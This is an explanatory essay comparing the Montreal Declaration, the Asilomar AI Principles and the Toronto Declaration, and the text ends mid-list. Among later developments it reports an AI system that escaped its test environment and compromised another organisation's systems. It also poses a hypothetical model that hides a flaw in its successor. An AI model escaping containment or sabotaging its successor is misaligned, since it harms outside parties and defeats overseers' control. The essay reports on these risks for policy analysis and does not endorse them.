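# The Montreal Declaration compared with the Asilomar AI Principles, the Toronto Declaration and corporate AI principles

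## The Montreal Declaration and its public consultation

In 2017 and 2018 universities, campaign groups, governments and companies published dozens of statements of AI principles, which are public, non-binding documents about how people should develop and use artificial intelligence. The Université de Montréal launched one of these, the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, on 4 December 2018. Its best-known contemporaries are the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, from a conference that kept only the principles 90% of attendees accepted; the Toronto Declaration of 2018, from the campaign groups Access Now and Amnesty International; and the principles that Google, Microsoft and other firms wrote for themselves. These texts differ in who wrote them, who else took part, what they cover, and how much space they give to long-term risk, meaning the possibility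 of catastrophic harm from AI systems much more capable than those of the time.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, counted 84 documents setting out ethical principles for AI, 88% of them from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19, government agencies 18, and universities and research institutes nine. The United States and Britain together accounted for more than a third, and the only Canadian document was the Montreal Declaration. No principle appeared in all 84. Five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or the duty to avoid harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Jobin and colleagues found that documents naming the same principles disagreed about what they meant, whom they bound and how to carry them out. Comparing the headings of two statements is therefore less informative than comparing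 the wording of their clauses and how people arrived at them.

### Drafting and consultation

Experts in ethics, law, public policy and AI drafted a preliminary Declaration based on seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. On 3 November 2017 the Université de Montréal began revising it through workshops with citizens, experts and stakeholders, a process the university called co-construction. Its *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI* reports 15 workshops over three months with more than 500 people, but that count includes experts, so the number of ordinary citizens was smaller. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who led the drafting, told Canada's parliament in testimony on openparliament.ca that there were over 20 events in eight months, mainly in Quebec but also in Paris and Brussels, along with an online consultation.

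Dilhac gave parliament three reasons for consulting the public as well as experts. First, AI affects everyone, so everyone should have a chance to speak about it. Second, its dilemmas involve many values at once, and experts have no special authority to settle such dilemmas in a diverse society. Third, the public will not trust a technology whose rules it had no part in making, though Dilhac called participation necessary but not sufficient for trust.

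Each workshop had three steps. The organisers first explained what AI is and what they expected of the participants. Groups of five to eight people, each with a facilitator, then discussed a scenario set in 2025, in education, health, smart cities, justice or work. One scenario concerned AlterEgo, a classroom AI that detects learning disabilities. Another followed a couple whose refrigerator, watches and phones passed data on their sleep and diet to their health insurer. In a third, a robot called Vigilo looked after an elderly woman with dementia and let her family check every interaction. Finally, each group turned its worries into recommendations. The education group recommended digital literacy training, the smart-city group an overhaul of the Consumer Protection Act, and the health group more open-source algorithms.

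The organisers sought participants in everyday settings. The Montréal Declaration's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)* lists "citizen cafés" at public libraries in and around Montreal and in Quebec City, most of them on weekends, a citizen discussion at Haïti House, and sessions inside an undergraduate course on ethics and internal security. Autumn activities included a retreat with about 50 union officials and employees, a discussion with writers', publishers' and performers' organisations, and the Paris workshop. Participants in the deliberation workshops had signed up for them, so they were unlikely to be a cross-section of Quebec. The process also did not reach much of the rest of Canada, which Dilhac said the team hoped to consult later. Jennifer Raso (2024), in *Responsible AI*, could not establish from the public record exactly who took part, what information the consultation's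 leaders received, or how far participants could dissent.

The Declaration's headings changed after the public consultation. The final text kept well-being, autonomy, privacy, democracy and responsibility from the draft, replaced justice with equity, dropped knowledge as a separate heading, and added solidarity, diversity inclusion, prudence and sustainable development. Some of the final clauses also resemble points raised in the consultation. The group discussing AlterEgo worried that a child would have to live with a data profile through every year of school, and the final text has a clause against locking people into a user profile, with education as its first example. The Vigilo group asked what would become of the responsibility of family and medical staff, and a clause under solidarity protects patients' relationships with both. An equity clause supporting "commons algorithms" is similar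 to the call for open-source algorithms.

These are only resemblances. The same university team prepared the scenarios, ran the workshops and drafted the clauses, so a citizen's proposal about school profiles may reflect a worry that was already in the scenario.

Senneville-Robert (2021), in *Reconfiguration des liens de collaboration entre acteurs industriels et universitaires*, a master's thesis on AI research in Montreal and Toronto, pressed this objection much harder. Participants read preparatory material at home and then worked through scenarios about issues the organisers had already chosen. This format tends to steer the answers. On this account, a few hundred citizens stood in for the whole population, and the text's promoters could claim democratic legitimacy for principles they had held from the start. The thesis cites an AI professor with no tie to the large Montreal labs who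 attended a workshop and called it demagogic validation of something already in place. The professor remarked that if people are asked whether robots should kill, of course everybody answers no.

The professor is one anonymous informant who attended one workshop, and part of the complaint looks overstated. The professor wanted to discuss companies that sell personal data now, but reported that the organisers talked about risks fifty years away. The published scenarios, however, were set seven years ahead, and the one about the insurer closely resembles the data-broker problem. The complaint about questions with only one possible answer is harder to dismiss. Few people oppose well-being or privacy, so a workshop can only test such values by making people choose between them. The insurance scenario did that, but it is unclear how often the others did.

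Academics remained responsible for the drafting. The credits list a writing team of eighteen, led by Dilhac and drawn almost entirely from Quebec universities and research institutes. Christophe Abrassart, a professor of design, ran the citizen deliberation, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was the most prominent member. Another member, Joëlle Pineau, was a professor at McGill University and also directed Facebook's AI lab in Montreal. Dilhac later told parliament that companies "must stop wanting to write the ethical principles instead of citizens and experts". One corporate lab director among eighteen writers falls far short of industry authorship, though her role is slightly at odds with his remark.

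Dilhac named two research funders as supporters of the university's initiative, the Fonds de recherche du Québec and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Montreal's AI sector was booming at the time. Senneville-Robert recalls that IVADO, a Montreal data-science institute, had won a grant of 93.6 million Canadian dollars in 2016, and that Google, Microsoft, Facebook and DeepMind had all opened research labs in the city. Researchers at IRIS, a Quebec research institute, argued that a reputation for ethics gave local firms a competitive "seal" and guaranteed citizens nothing. The sector did stand to gain from such a declaration, but it is less clear that the sector's interests shaped the wording, since several clauses require things that few companies would volunteer.

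### The ten principles

The final text has ten principles with some 60 sub-clauses, and the consultation also produced 35 policy recommendations. The principles are not ranked. Dilhac gave parliament the example of medical data, where privacy may be limited provided that the use improves patients' health and each patient consents.

The first principle, well-being, requires AI systems to "permit the growth of the well-being of all sentient beings", which includes other animals able to feel as well as humans. This was rare; Jobin and colleagues cite one document for benefit to "all sentient creatures" and six for benefit to "humanity". The Montréal Declaration develops the idea only a little. It lets people pursue their preferences so long as they harm no other sentient being, and a clause under solidarity discourages cruelty to robots that look like humans or animals. It doesn't mention farming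 or animal experiments.

The principles of autonomy and privacy are more familiar but include some specific demands. Developers should avoid creating dependency through attention-capturing techniques or by imitating human traits in ways that could lead people to mistake a machine for a person. People have a right to disconnect in their private lives, and a service may not require them to give up control of their data in exchange for access. Under the solidarity principle, AI should not replace people in work that depends on human relationships. Jobin and colleagues found solidarity or a closely related value in only six of their 84 documents, making it the rarest of the eleven values they tracked, but Dilhac exaggerated when he told parliament that no other document had this principle.

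Democratic participation is the longest principle and probably the most demanding. Public authorities and stakeholders must always have access to the code of algorithms, "whether public or private", to check and control them, so a company that complied would have to open its proprietary code to inspectors. When a public authority uses an algorithm to make decisions, everyone must have access to the code, unless misuse carries a high risk of serious danger. If a decision affects someone's life or reputation, that person must be able to get a justification in plain language, like one they would expect from a human decision-maker. Citizens should also be able to deliberate on the objectives and limits of use of public systems that greatly affect their lives.

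The equity and diversity inclusion principles cover economic issues as well as discrimination. Developers must not create, reinforce or reproduce discrimination. Working conditions must be acceptable at every stage from the mining of raw materials to recycling, and society should recognise what users do online as labour that creates value. There should also be enough variety among AI services to prevent monopolies. The sustainable development principle covers the hardware's energy efficiency, greenhouse gas emissions, electronic waste and damage to biodiversity. Only 14 of the 84 documents in the 2019 survey mentioned sustainability.

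The Montreal Declaration's principle on responsibility states that "The decision to kill must always be made by human beings". This does not ban weapons that use AI, but it rules out giving them the final decision and keeps people responsible for it. The principle opens by holding that only humans can bear responsibility for decisions based on a system's recommendations. Yet a later clause says that when a reliable system, used as intended, causes harm, it is "not reasonable to place blame" on those who developed or used it. Together, these clauses leave some harms with no responsible party, although the principle was meant to keep people responsible. A law could still make someone pay for such harms, since legal liability does not always require blame, but the Declaration leaves that to legislators.

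The prudence principle, where one would expect to find long-term risk, hardly addresses it. Its clauses deal with harmful uses of research, safety tests before a product reaches the market, and the public sharing of errors. Nothing in the Montréal Declaration concerns superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field) or systems that improve themselves. The one clause that might bear on a catastrophe supports restricting access to an algorithm when its misuse endangers public health or safety and "has a high probability of occurrence". Read literally, this excludes a disaster with a one-in-a-hundred chance, however large. The preamble describes the "first danger" of AI as the illusion "that we can master the future through calculations", a worry about technocrats that has little to do with AI escaping human control.

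### Criticism and a partial defence

Raso, a legal scholar at McGill, treats the Declaration as an attempt at self-regulation that resembles public law but lacks its "teeth", since it provides for no licences, complaints process or penalties. Raso's main argument concerns two distinctions that run through the text. The first is between artificial and natural intelligence, as in the preamble's claim that machines can now do tasks "of which natural intelligence alone was thought capable". Raso argues that this distinction hides how decisions are made. When a government refuses someone a benefit, the refusal comes from software, databases, officials and an agency's rules working together, so considering the machine apart from the rest means looking for responsibility in the wrong place. The second distinction separates the future from the present and past. The Declaration presents harm as a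 future possibility, although algorithmic systems had already done well-documented harm to vulnerable people by 2018.

The first criticism fits the text fairly well. All five sub-clauses under well-being have AI systems or their use as the grammatical subject, with verbs such as "must help", "must allow" and "must not become". The Declaration's clauses rarely specify which ministry, firm or manager has to make the systems comply. One exception is a clause under which public institutions and businesses in dangerous sectors should disclose errors, and others deal with health care systems, supply chains and the people who authorise a crime. Raso concedes that some passages imply a whole network of actors, but the Declaration does not assign a duty to each of them.

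The charge about the future is partly right, because the text neither names nor prohibits any existing system. *How to translate artificial intelligence?* (Roberge, Senneville and Morin, 2020) makes a related point, repeated by Raso, that the drafters never asked whether some surveillance technologies should be illegal. Senneville also wrote the thesis on the consultation, so these two critiques are not independent. But the text also addresses problems that already existed. Its ban on systems that "reproduce" discrimination assumes that discrimination already exists, and filter bubbles, attention-capturing design and data profiles were all common in 2018.

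Raso's criticism of the phrase "sentient beings" fails. Raso suspects that the phrase could serve to divide populations, links it to the history of eugenics, and suggests that hierarchies of race and gender would be acceptable under the text. But the text's equity principle forbids discrimination based on "social, sexual, ethnic, cultural, or religious differences", and the most natural reading of "all sentient beings" extends concern to animals. Raso's criticism of the clause that tolerates "ill-being" where it leads to a greater well-being is stronger, because the text does not specify who decides that the trade is worth it, or for whom.

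Raso also blames the composition of the team, which had no experts from race studies, disability studies, media studies or science and technology studies. The consulted experts did include a coordinator of patient partnerships and IVADO's diversity coordinator, but they were advisers and did not do the writing.

Ben Wagner, a critic of corporate ethics codes, complained in testimony to the Canadian parliament (openparliament.ca) about ethical frameworks with no clear institutions behind them, but he explicitly exempted the Montreal Declaration. He did not explain the exemption at length. He said a serious framework needs external participation, external oversight, transparent decision-making and a non-arbitrary list of standards. He added that ethics cannot substitute for fundamental rights.

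The Declaration does only partly well by that list. It had far more external participation than a company's in-house code, but no external body checks whether signatories comply, and Raso's unanswered questions about the consultation count against its transparency. The team's intentions were at least consistent with Wagner's warning about rights. Dilhac told parliament that the text was non-binding groundwork for standards and legislation, comparable to the Helsinki Declaration in bioethics, and that the team was working to turn the principles into human rights for a digital society. If the exemption is fair, it is because the team never offered the text as a replacement for law.

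### The Declaration since 2018

Mila, the city's main AI research institute, backed the declaration and invited all citizens to sign it in its *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). According to a presentation by Abitbol (2021), 2,369 citizens and 198 organisations had signed by November 2021. That is a modest total for three years. The AI professor in Senneville-Robert's thesis knew of companies that had refused, including one whose lawyers thought the text contained nothing a firm could legally commit to.

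The Declaration's most substantial offshoot was an international observatory on the social effects of AI. In December 2018 Quebec chose a consortium led by Lyse Langlois, a member of the writing team, to set it up, with funding of more than two million Canadian dollars a year for at least five years. The observatory brought together over 150 researchers, most of them in the social sciences, to study AI, run public deliberations and advise policymakers. It does not enforce the Declaration. Raso reports that the office of Quebec's chief scientist promoted and relied on the Declaration, which was still a common reference point in Canadian discussions of AI ethics in 2024.

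Later projects have been smaller. The Montréal Declaration team (2022) published a review of the first four years after consulting the authors, partners and signatory organisations. In early 2023 Catherine Régis, another of the original authors, and Marco Laverdière published a model code of ethics for health professionals who use AI, and a Japanese translation followed in March. Both appear in the Montréal Declaration's *Improving access to AI for persons with disabilities*. The Declaration's website also lists, for the same year, a play about responsible AI and a grant of $13,276 for a project on access to AI for disabled people. Raso had noted the absence of disabled scholars from the drafting team.

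A project report from the Montréal Declaration (2024) returned to the principle of responsibility. It set out a plan to ask companies and institutions how receptive they would be to a richer notion of responsibility, and it cited dangers raised in the old 2025 scenarios, including the hacking of centralised systems, social exclusion and the loss of autonomy.

<!-- Note for the editor: I left out the 2018 overview by Gibert, Mondin and Chicoisne (S8). It is Part 2 of the full 2018 report, which the research tool refused as "not to be used". If that refusal does not extend to the overview, it can go in after "The ten principles". -->

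## The Asilomar AI Principles and long-term risk

Yoshua Bengio, one of the drafters of the Montreal Declaration, knew the debate about long-term risk at first hand. He had signed the Asilomar AI Principles almost two years before the Declaration came out, and the last five of those 23 principles deal with AI far more capable than anything that existed in 2017. The Asilomar principles came from a conference held at Asilomar, California, in January 2017 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies.

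### How the Institute arrived at the list

More than 100 people attended, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*. The Future of Life Institute's profile of its conferences calls them "invite-only".

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the Asilomar principles were developed. The organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of opinions about how to manage the technology, and merged the overlapping ones into a draft. They then surveyed the conference invitees and revised the draft heavily. At the conference, small groups discussed the draft, added several principles, reworded others and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one. The organisers then polled all the participants on every version and kept only those that at least 90% supported.

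A 90% vote is good evidence that few people in the room rejected a given principle, but much weaker evidence of what AI researchers in general thought. The Institute chose the guests, and people who already took large-scale risks seriously were probably more likely to be invited and to accept. The rule also applied to each principle separately, so every participant could have rejected at least one. With 100 voters, this would happen if a different ten people rejected each of ten principles.

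A high threshold also favors wording that is hard to oppose. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the list but said in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* that he was "a little bit torn". He disliked the wording of many principles and thought some mattered far more than others, which a list of equally approved items cannot show. He added that many of the principles would apply just as well to biotech or pesticides.

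Unlike Montreal's, the Asilomar process had no public workshops, but it had a published rule for what went into the text. The Montreal writing team decided for itself what to take from its consultation. Outsiders still cannot reconstruct the Asilomar debate in any detail, because the Institute's account omits the rejected versions and participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids attributing remarks to a speaker.

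Anyone could sign the principles online, and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking both did. More than 1,500 people had signed by the end of January 2017, according to CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre on existential risk whose co-founders spoke at the conference. The official text, the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), now shows 5,720 signatures, including 1,797 from AI and robotics researchers. A California resolution introduced in June 2023 gives the same total, so the list seems to have stopped growing.

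### What the principles cover

The first five principles concern research: its goals, funding for work on safety and social effects, contact with policymakers, a cooperative culture, and avoiding a race in which teams cut corners on safety. The next thirteen, on ethics and values, include privacy, shared prosperity, human control over which decisions to delegate, and value alignment, meaning that a highly autonomous system's goals and behaviour should match human values.

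Much of this overlaps with Montreal, though Asilomar's wording is usually looser. Asilomar's principle on weapons is only that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided, whereas Montreal reserves the decision to kill for human beings. Weld objected that the Asilomar wording assigned no one a duty, since each side in a race can blame the other. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Asilomar AI Principles* says the list calls for avoiding unfair bias, but none of the 23 principles mentions bias or discrimination. None mentions the environment either.

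The "longer-term issues" begin with principle 19, capability caution, which advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI because experts disagree. The principle does not predict superintelligence, but it is one-sided because it warns against being certain that progress will stall but not that it will continue.

Principle 20 (Importance) states that advanced AI might profoundly change life on Earth and deserves matching care and resources. The principle covers great benefits as well as disasters.

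Principle 21 requires planning and mitigation for AI risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", to be "commensurate with their expected impact". Existential risks are those that threaten humanity's survival or its whole future. Expected impact is normally the probability of an event multiplied by its size. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people therefore has an expected toll of eight million lives and would justify an enormous effort, even though the disaster is very unlikely. Montreal's clause on restricting access to dangerous algorithms would not cover this risk, because it requires a high probability. The weakness of the Asilomar approach is that it depends on an estimate of the probability, and the principle offers no method for making one.

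Principle 22 covers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or build better successors, and each improvement helps produce the next. Systems designed to do this, or to copy themselves, in ways that could lead to rapid growth "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". Of the 23 principles, only this one, the one on risks, and one on personal data and liberty use "must". The rest mostly use "should".

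Principle 23, on the common good, states that people should develop superintelligence only if it serves ethical ideals that are widely held and benefits everyone "rather than one state or organization". OpenAI's Charter, published the following year, contains a similar commitment. The principle restricts the purpose of superintelligence but does not require proof that anyone can control it.

The Montréal Declaration has no equivalent of these five. Its prudence principle opens by requiring everyone involved in AI development to anticipate harmful consequences "as far as possible" and take measures to avoid them. Interpreted broadly, this duty could cover human extinction. However, the clauses below it, from dual use (research that people can turn to good or harmful ends) to testing before sale, concern misuse by people and faulty products rather than capable systems that pursue goals nobody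 intended. Another clause, under democratic participation, says that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all", which would make it harder to keep a dangerous method secret.

### An AI system that builds its successor

Suppose a company has a model that writes training code, runs experiments and chooses the settings for the next model, while researchers only pick the overall goal. The company uses this model only internally.

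Asilomar's principle 22 seems to apply, but it covers systems "designed to" improve themselves, and the company could reply that it designed a general coding assistant and merely found it useful for AI research. On any sensible reading the principle still applies, since the effect is the same. The company would then have to adopt strict safety and control measures, but the principle doesn't specify a test, an inspector or a point at which work has to stop, so in practice the company would judge its own compliance.

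Montreal's requirement of testing before a product reaches the market would not apply, because this model is never put on the market. The clause that reserves final decisions for humans would not apply either, because it concerns decisions affecting a person's life, quality of life or reputation. But the principle of democratic participation gives public authorities access to private code for "verification and control purposes". It also requires that people be able to verify at all times that systems do what their makers programmed them to do, and that the discovery of unexpected effects and security breaches be reported to the authorities. If the model hid a flaw in its successor, an official could at least demand to see the code. The code alone might not reveal much, since the behaviour of a modern AI system depends largely on numerical weights that it learns in training. Montreal never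 mentions self-improvement, but it still offers an outside inspector more than Asilomar does.

The Toronto Declaration does not address AI that builds AI. Its duties concern discrimination and other harm to human rights, so they would apply to the resulting system's effects on people but not to how it was built.

### Weld's objection and Yampolskiy's reply

Weld agreed with principle 19 as a statement about evidence, but he was bothered by the suggestion that superhuman general AI might arrive soon, which he called "a distraction" from nearer and potentially devastating problems. He worried more about job loss and about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill than about a system deciding to kill on its own. He similarly said that nobody could oppose the precautions in principle 21, but that its wording implied existential risk from AI was significantly likely.

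Weld's best argument was that danger depends less on a system's intelligence than on its autonomy, meaning how much it can do and what constrains it. Knight Capital's trading system lost $440 million in 45 minutes, though it was far less intelligent than AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which could not hurt anyone. Weld still applauded support for research on general AI.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took the opposite position in an interview with Conn (2017). He argued that people working on AI safety should assume that AI will become "maximally capable" and prepare for that, just as designers in cryptography assume the worst case, such as an attacker with great resources. He said, "If we are wrong we will still be in great shape." He added that even a small probability of extinction matters greatly once multiplied by the number of people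 it would affect. He also expected humans to lose all control over superintelligent systems.

The cryptography comparison leaves out the resources that preparation requires. Preparing for a strong attacker usually means a longer key and some extra computing, while preparing for superintelligence takes money, researchers and political attention. If these are scarce, a society that guesses wrong will have neglected something else, which is Weld's complaint. But Weld offered no evidence that concern about one kind of risk drains effort from the other, and some of the work he wanted serves both. He said himself that people would need explanations from AI systems, and constraints on autonomous ones, long before general AI existed.

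### From principles to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute later went well beyond its own principles. On 22 March 2023 it called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its letter, *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*, quoted principle 20 and then stated that "this level of planning and management is not happening". The institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists 31,810 signatures for the letter.

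In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By mid-2026 the institute had counted 134,015 signatures, more than 23 times as many as for Asilomar. However, the institute sought mass public support for the statement, whereas almost a third of Asilomar's signatories were AI or robotics researchers, so the totals measure different kinds of support.

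Principle 23 allowed for building superintelligence for the right purpose, whereas the 2025 statement would prohibit it by default. The two are compatible if one thinks that no existing safeguard is proportionate to the risk, which is the standard principle 21 sets. The 2023 letter had already made a similar argument. The demand for public buy-in is a bigger departure from 2017, when the organisers polled only their guests. It brought the Institute closer to the position of the Montreal organisers, who consulted the public because AI affects everyone.

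Governments did little with the original principles. California's legislature adopted a resolution supporting them in 2018, ACR 215, and a member introduced another, ACR 96, in June 2023. *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), the text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists all 23 principles and "expresses its support" for them as guiding values for AI development and public policy. It instructs only the chief clerk, who is to send out copies, and creates no duty for any company or agency. AGORA gives 30 November 2024 as the date ACR 96 was enacted, but that is the day California's two-year session ends and unfinished measures lapse, so the date is poor evidence that the legislature passed it.

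### Recursive self-improvement in 2026

Weld said in 2017 that "maybe someday in the distant future" AI systems would be able to build other AI systems. Nine years later, they were doing a good part of the work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was merging by May. In one experiment, teams of Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability in a week, and the agents closed 97%. People still chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic concluded that AI could not yet design its own successor unaided. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark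 put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%.

Anthropic also said that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It said this would be hard because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that continued in secret could take the lead. In July, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, as Willison recorded.

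Some researchers are distrustful. Scientific American noted that Anthropic's call came days after the company had confidentially filed to go public, and quoted Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech on the companies' "hype train". The motive is fair to question, but questioning it doesn't establish whether the acceleration is real. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research.

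Two bills in Congress take very different approaches to the problem that principle 22 left open. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have a federal centre track how well AI systems do AI research, and let evaluators who work with a company ask how much of that research goes unreviewed by humans. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Rep. George Whitesides' office, explains that a system had broken out of its test environment and compromised another organisation's live systems, and that no federal agency had any advance view of it.

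*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would outlaw superintelligence, pause advanced development until a new federal agency has written rules, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. It would also ban any system with a listed "precursor" trait, including the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement, and that its sponsors say today's models can already automate such research. By the sponsors' own description, the ban would therefore cover systems now in use. In November Casar called a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Neither bill has become law.

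Events have supported Yampolskiy's advice to prepare early more than Weld's sense of the timing. They have also supported Weld's point about autonomy, since the system that broke out of its test environment did real damage without being superintelligent. The two kinds of risk are now harder to treat as competing priorities, because the systems that speed up AI research can also carry out cyberattacks.

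### Bengio's change of emphasis

Bengio's view in 2017 was closer to Weld's than to Yampolskiy's. In *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (Conn, 2017), he said he had not thought much about AI safety before the conference. He found the discussions inspiring but wanted more attention to people misusing AI. He called shared prosperity "very central to the safety question" because inequality makes misuse more likely. He thought it was too strong to say that designers could assure a system's alignment with human values, and would have preferred them to promise to do their best.

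Much of that outlook reappears in the Montreal text's clauses on inequality and dual use. Bengio had warned that a demand for explanations might end up barring machine learning from public use, yet the Declaration requires that decisions affecting a person's life always be justifiable in plain language. It defines justification as disclosure of the most important factors, which is less than a full explanation and may have been intended to meet his concern.

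By October 2026, loss of control had become Bengio's main subject. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) admitted to having "minimized the arguments" of colleagues who thought AI unsafe, because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He had told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would fix them in time. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 changed his mind. He now condemned frontier AI companies' "relentless" pace towards recursive self-improvement and urged employees who put safety first to leave. His alternative was LawZero, a Montreal non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

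The essay's statement that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable" is stricter than Asilomar's principle 21, which weighs precautions against expected impact, and far stricter than the Montreal clause, which restricts access only when dangerous misuse is highly probable. Some of Bengio's practical demands have changed less. The same month, he joined Hinton and some 400 other scientists in calling for an international AI regulator and for AI security breaches to be made public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). In 2018 the Montreal Declaration had already asked for such breaches to be reported, though only to the authorities and the people affected.

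## The Toronto Declaration and human rights law

The Montreal Declaration and the Asilomar AI Principles both introduced new principles. The Toronto Declaration is based on the view that human rights law already contained much of what was needed. It sets out what that law requires of governments and companies that use machine learning, the family of AI methods in which a program learns patterns from data, and it concentrates on discrimination.

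### Authors, launch and endorsements

Five policy specialists from Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now wrote the original document, according to the two groups' *Authors*. A seven-member steering committee helped shape it. The committee included Solon Barocas of Cornell University, who works on fairness in machine learning, and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. On 15 May 2018, 32 people met to discuss and edit the text at the Toronto offices of Element AI, an AI company that Yoshua Bengio had co-founded. Most came from campaign groups and universities, but the participants also included a Facebook policy manager, an Element AI research executive, and officials from the UN human rights office and Canada's foreign ministry.

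The two organisations launched the Declaration the next day at RightsCon, Access Now's conference on human rights and technology. The text shows signs of this haste, such as a heading that ends "promoting diversity and inclusion diversity".

Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation endorsed the Toronto Declaration at its launch, and Access Now (2018) hoped that civil society, companies and states would all adopt it. The list of supporters has 24 civil society organisations, three academic centres and six individuals, but no names under its tech sector heading. It includes no government; the closest is the Munich embassy of Užupis, a neighbourhood of Vilnius that playfully declared itself a republic. Eight of the 24 organisations had sent people to the drafting day, so the list shows less outside support than its length suggests.

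### Two versions of the text

The version now on the Toronto Declaration's website differs from the one launched at RightsCon, although both carry the same date. The launch text, *The Toronto Declaration*, opens with the need to examine "the positive and negative implications of these technologies". The revised text, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, changes this to "the impact of this technology on human rights" and adds that the signatories are "increasingly concerned" about discrimination.

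The most important change is that a company that finds the risk of discrimination too high, or impossible to reduce, "should not deploy" the system. The launch text said only that it "should consider not deploying" it. The launch text also called for penalties only where an organisation had failed to take appropriate action, whereas the revision calls for remedies for victims without that condition. The revision made the conclusion less strict, however, by adding "where possible" to its call for governments and companies to avoid discrimination.

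August 2018 is the most likely date for the revision. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (2024) cites an Access Now copy with "08-2018" in its file name, stored in a folder for that month. If that date is right, the Montreal Declaration was still the draft with seven values when the revised text cited it.

### The argument from existing law

The Toronto Declaration bases its argument on treaties that states have already joined. Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits discrimination in any field that public authorities regulate. International law defines discrimination as a distinction, on grounds such as race, sex or national origin, that has the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights. The word "effect" matters for machine learning because a model can disadvantage an ethnic group without anyone intending it,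 and even without data on ethnicity if postcodes or surnames stand in for it.

A state that replaces an official with an algorithm still has a duty not to discriminate. It must also prevent private companies from discriminating, through legislation if necessary. Companies have a separate responsibility under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which expect them to respect rights whether or not their government requires it. The Toronto Declaration concludes that debates about AI should start from these standards, and that a new list of ethical values could not replace them.

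OpenGlobalRights' *New human rights principles on artificial intelligence*, an account from inside Amnesty, explains why this seemed urgent. Amnesty had found wide interest in AI ethics, including among businesses, but human rights were rarely mentioned more than in passing. Some people also argued that AI ethics should depend on culture. Amnesty feared that this would give people different levels of protection from a technology that crosses borders.

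The argument is stronger for states than for companies. Access Now's launch statement described the Declaration's framework as "legally binding", which is only partly true. The treaties bind the states that ratified them, but the Guiding Principles are not a treaty. A company that ignores them breaks the law only where national legislation imposes the same duty. The Declaration accordingly uses "obligations" for states and "responsibilities" for companies.

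Existing law also has gaps. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law*, a 2021 primer, points out that AI can sort people unjustly by characteristics that discrimination law does not traditionally protect. For example, an insurer's model might penalise people who shop at night. The drafters treated the list of protected grounds as open-ended, so a court could extend it, but someone would first have to notice the pattern and sue. This is a reason to keep ethical principles as well as law, and the revised text allows for both by offering human rights law as a foundation for ethical frameworks.

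### Duties of states and companies

The Toronto Declaration says that states must investigate a system for discrimination before they use it and throughout its life, and, where possible, before they develop or buy it. It suggests impact assessments, trials before release, live audits and independent review, but introduces them with "This may include", so these methods are optional.

The Toronto Declaration calls on public bodies to disclose where they use machine learning, explain in accessible terms how it reaches decisions, and record what they did about discrimination. They should avoid "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can adequately examine, and never use them in high-risk contexts. Oversight should include training for officials and scrutiny by independent bodies, including courts when necessary. A government keeps all its obligations when it hires a contractor.

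Companies should carry out human rights due diligence, meaning the steps a company takes to identify, prevent and disclose harm that it may do to people's rights. The process has three steps:

1. **Identify the risk.** The company looks for direct discrimination and for apparently neutral rules with unequal effects. It checks for unrepresentative training data and consults affected groups and independent experts.
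2. **Prevent the harm and track the results.** It corrects the model and its data, submits systems with a significant risk to outside auditors, and monitors them in use. If the risk remains too high, it does not deploy the system in that context.
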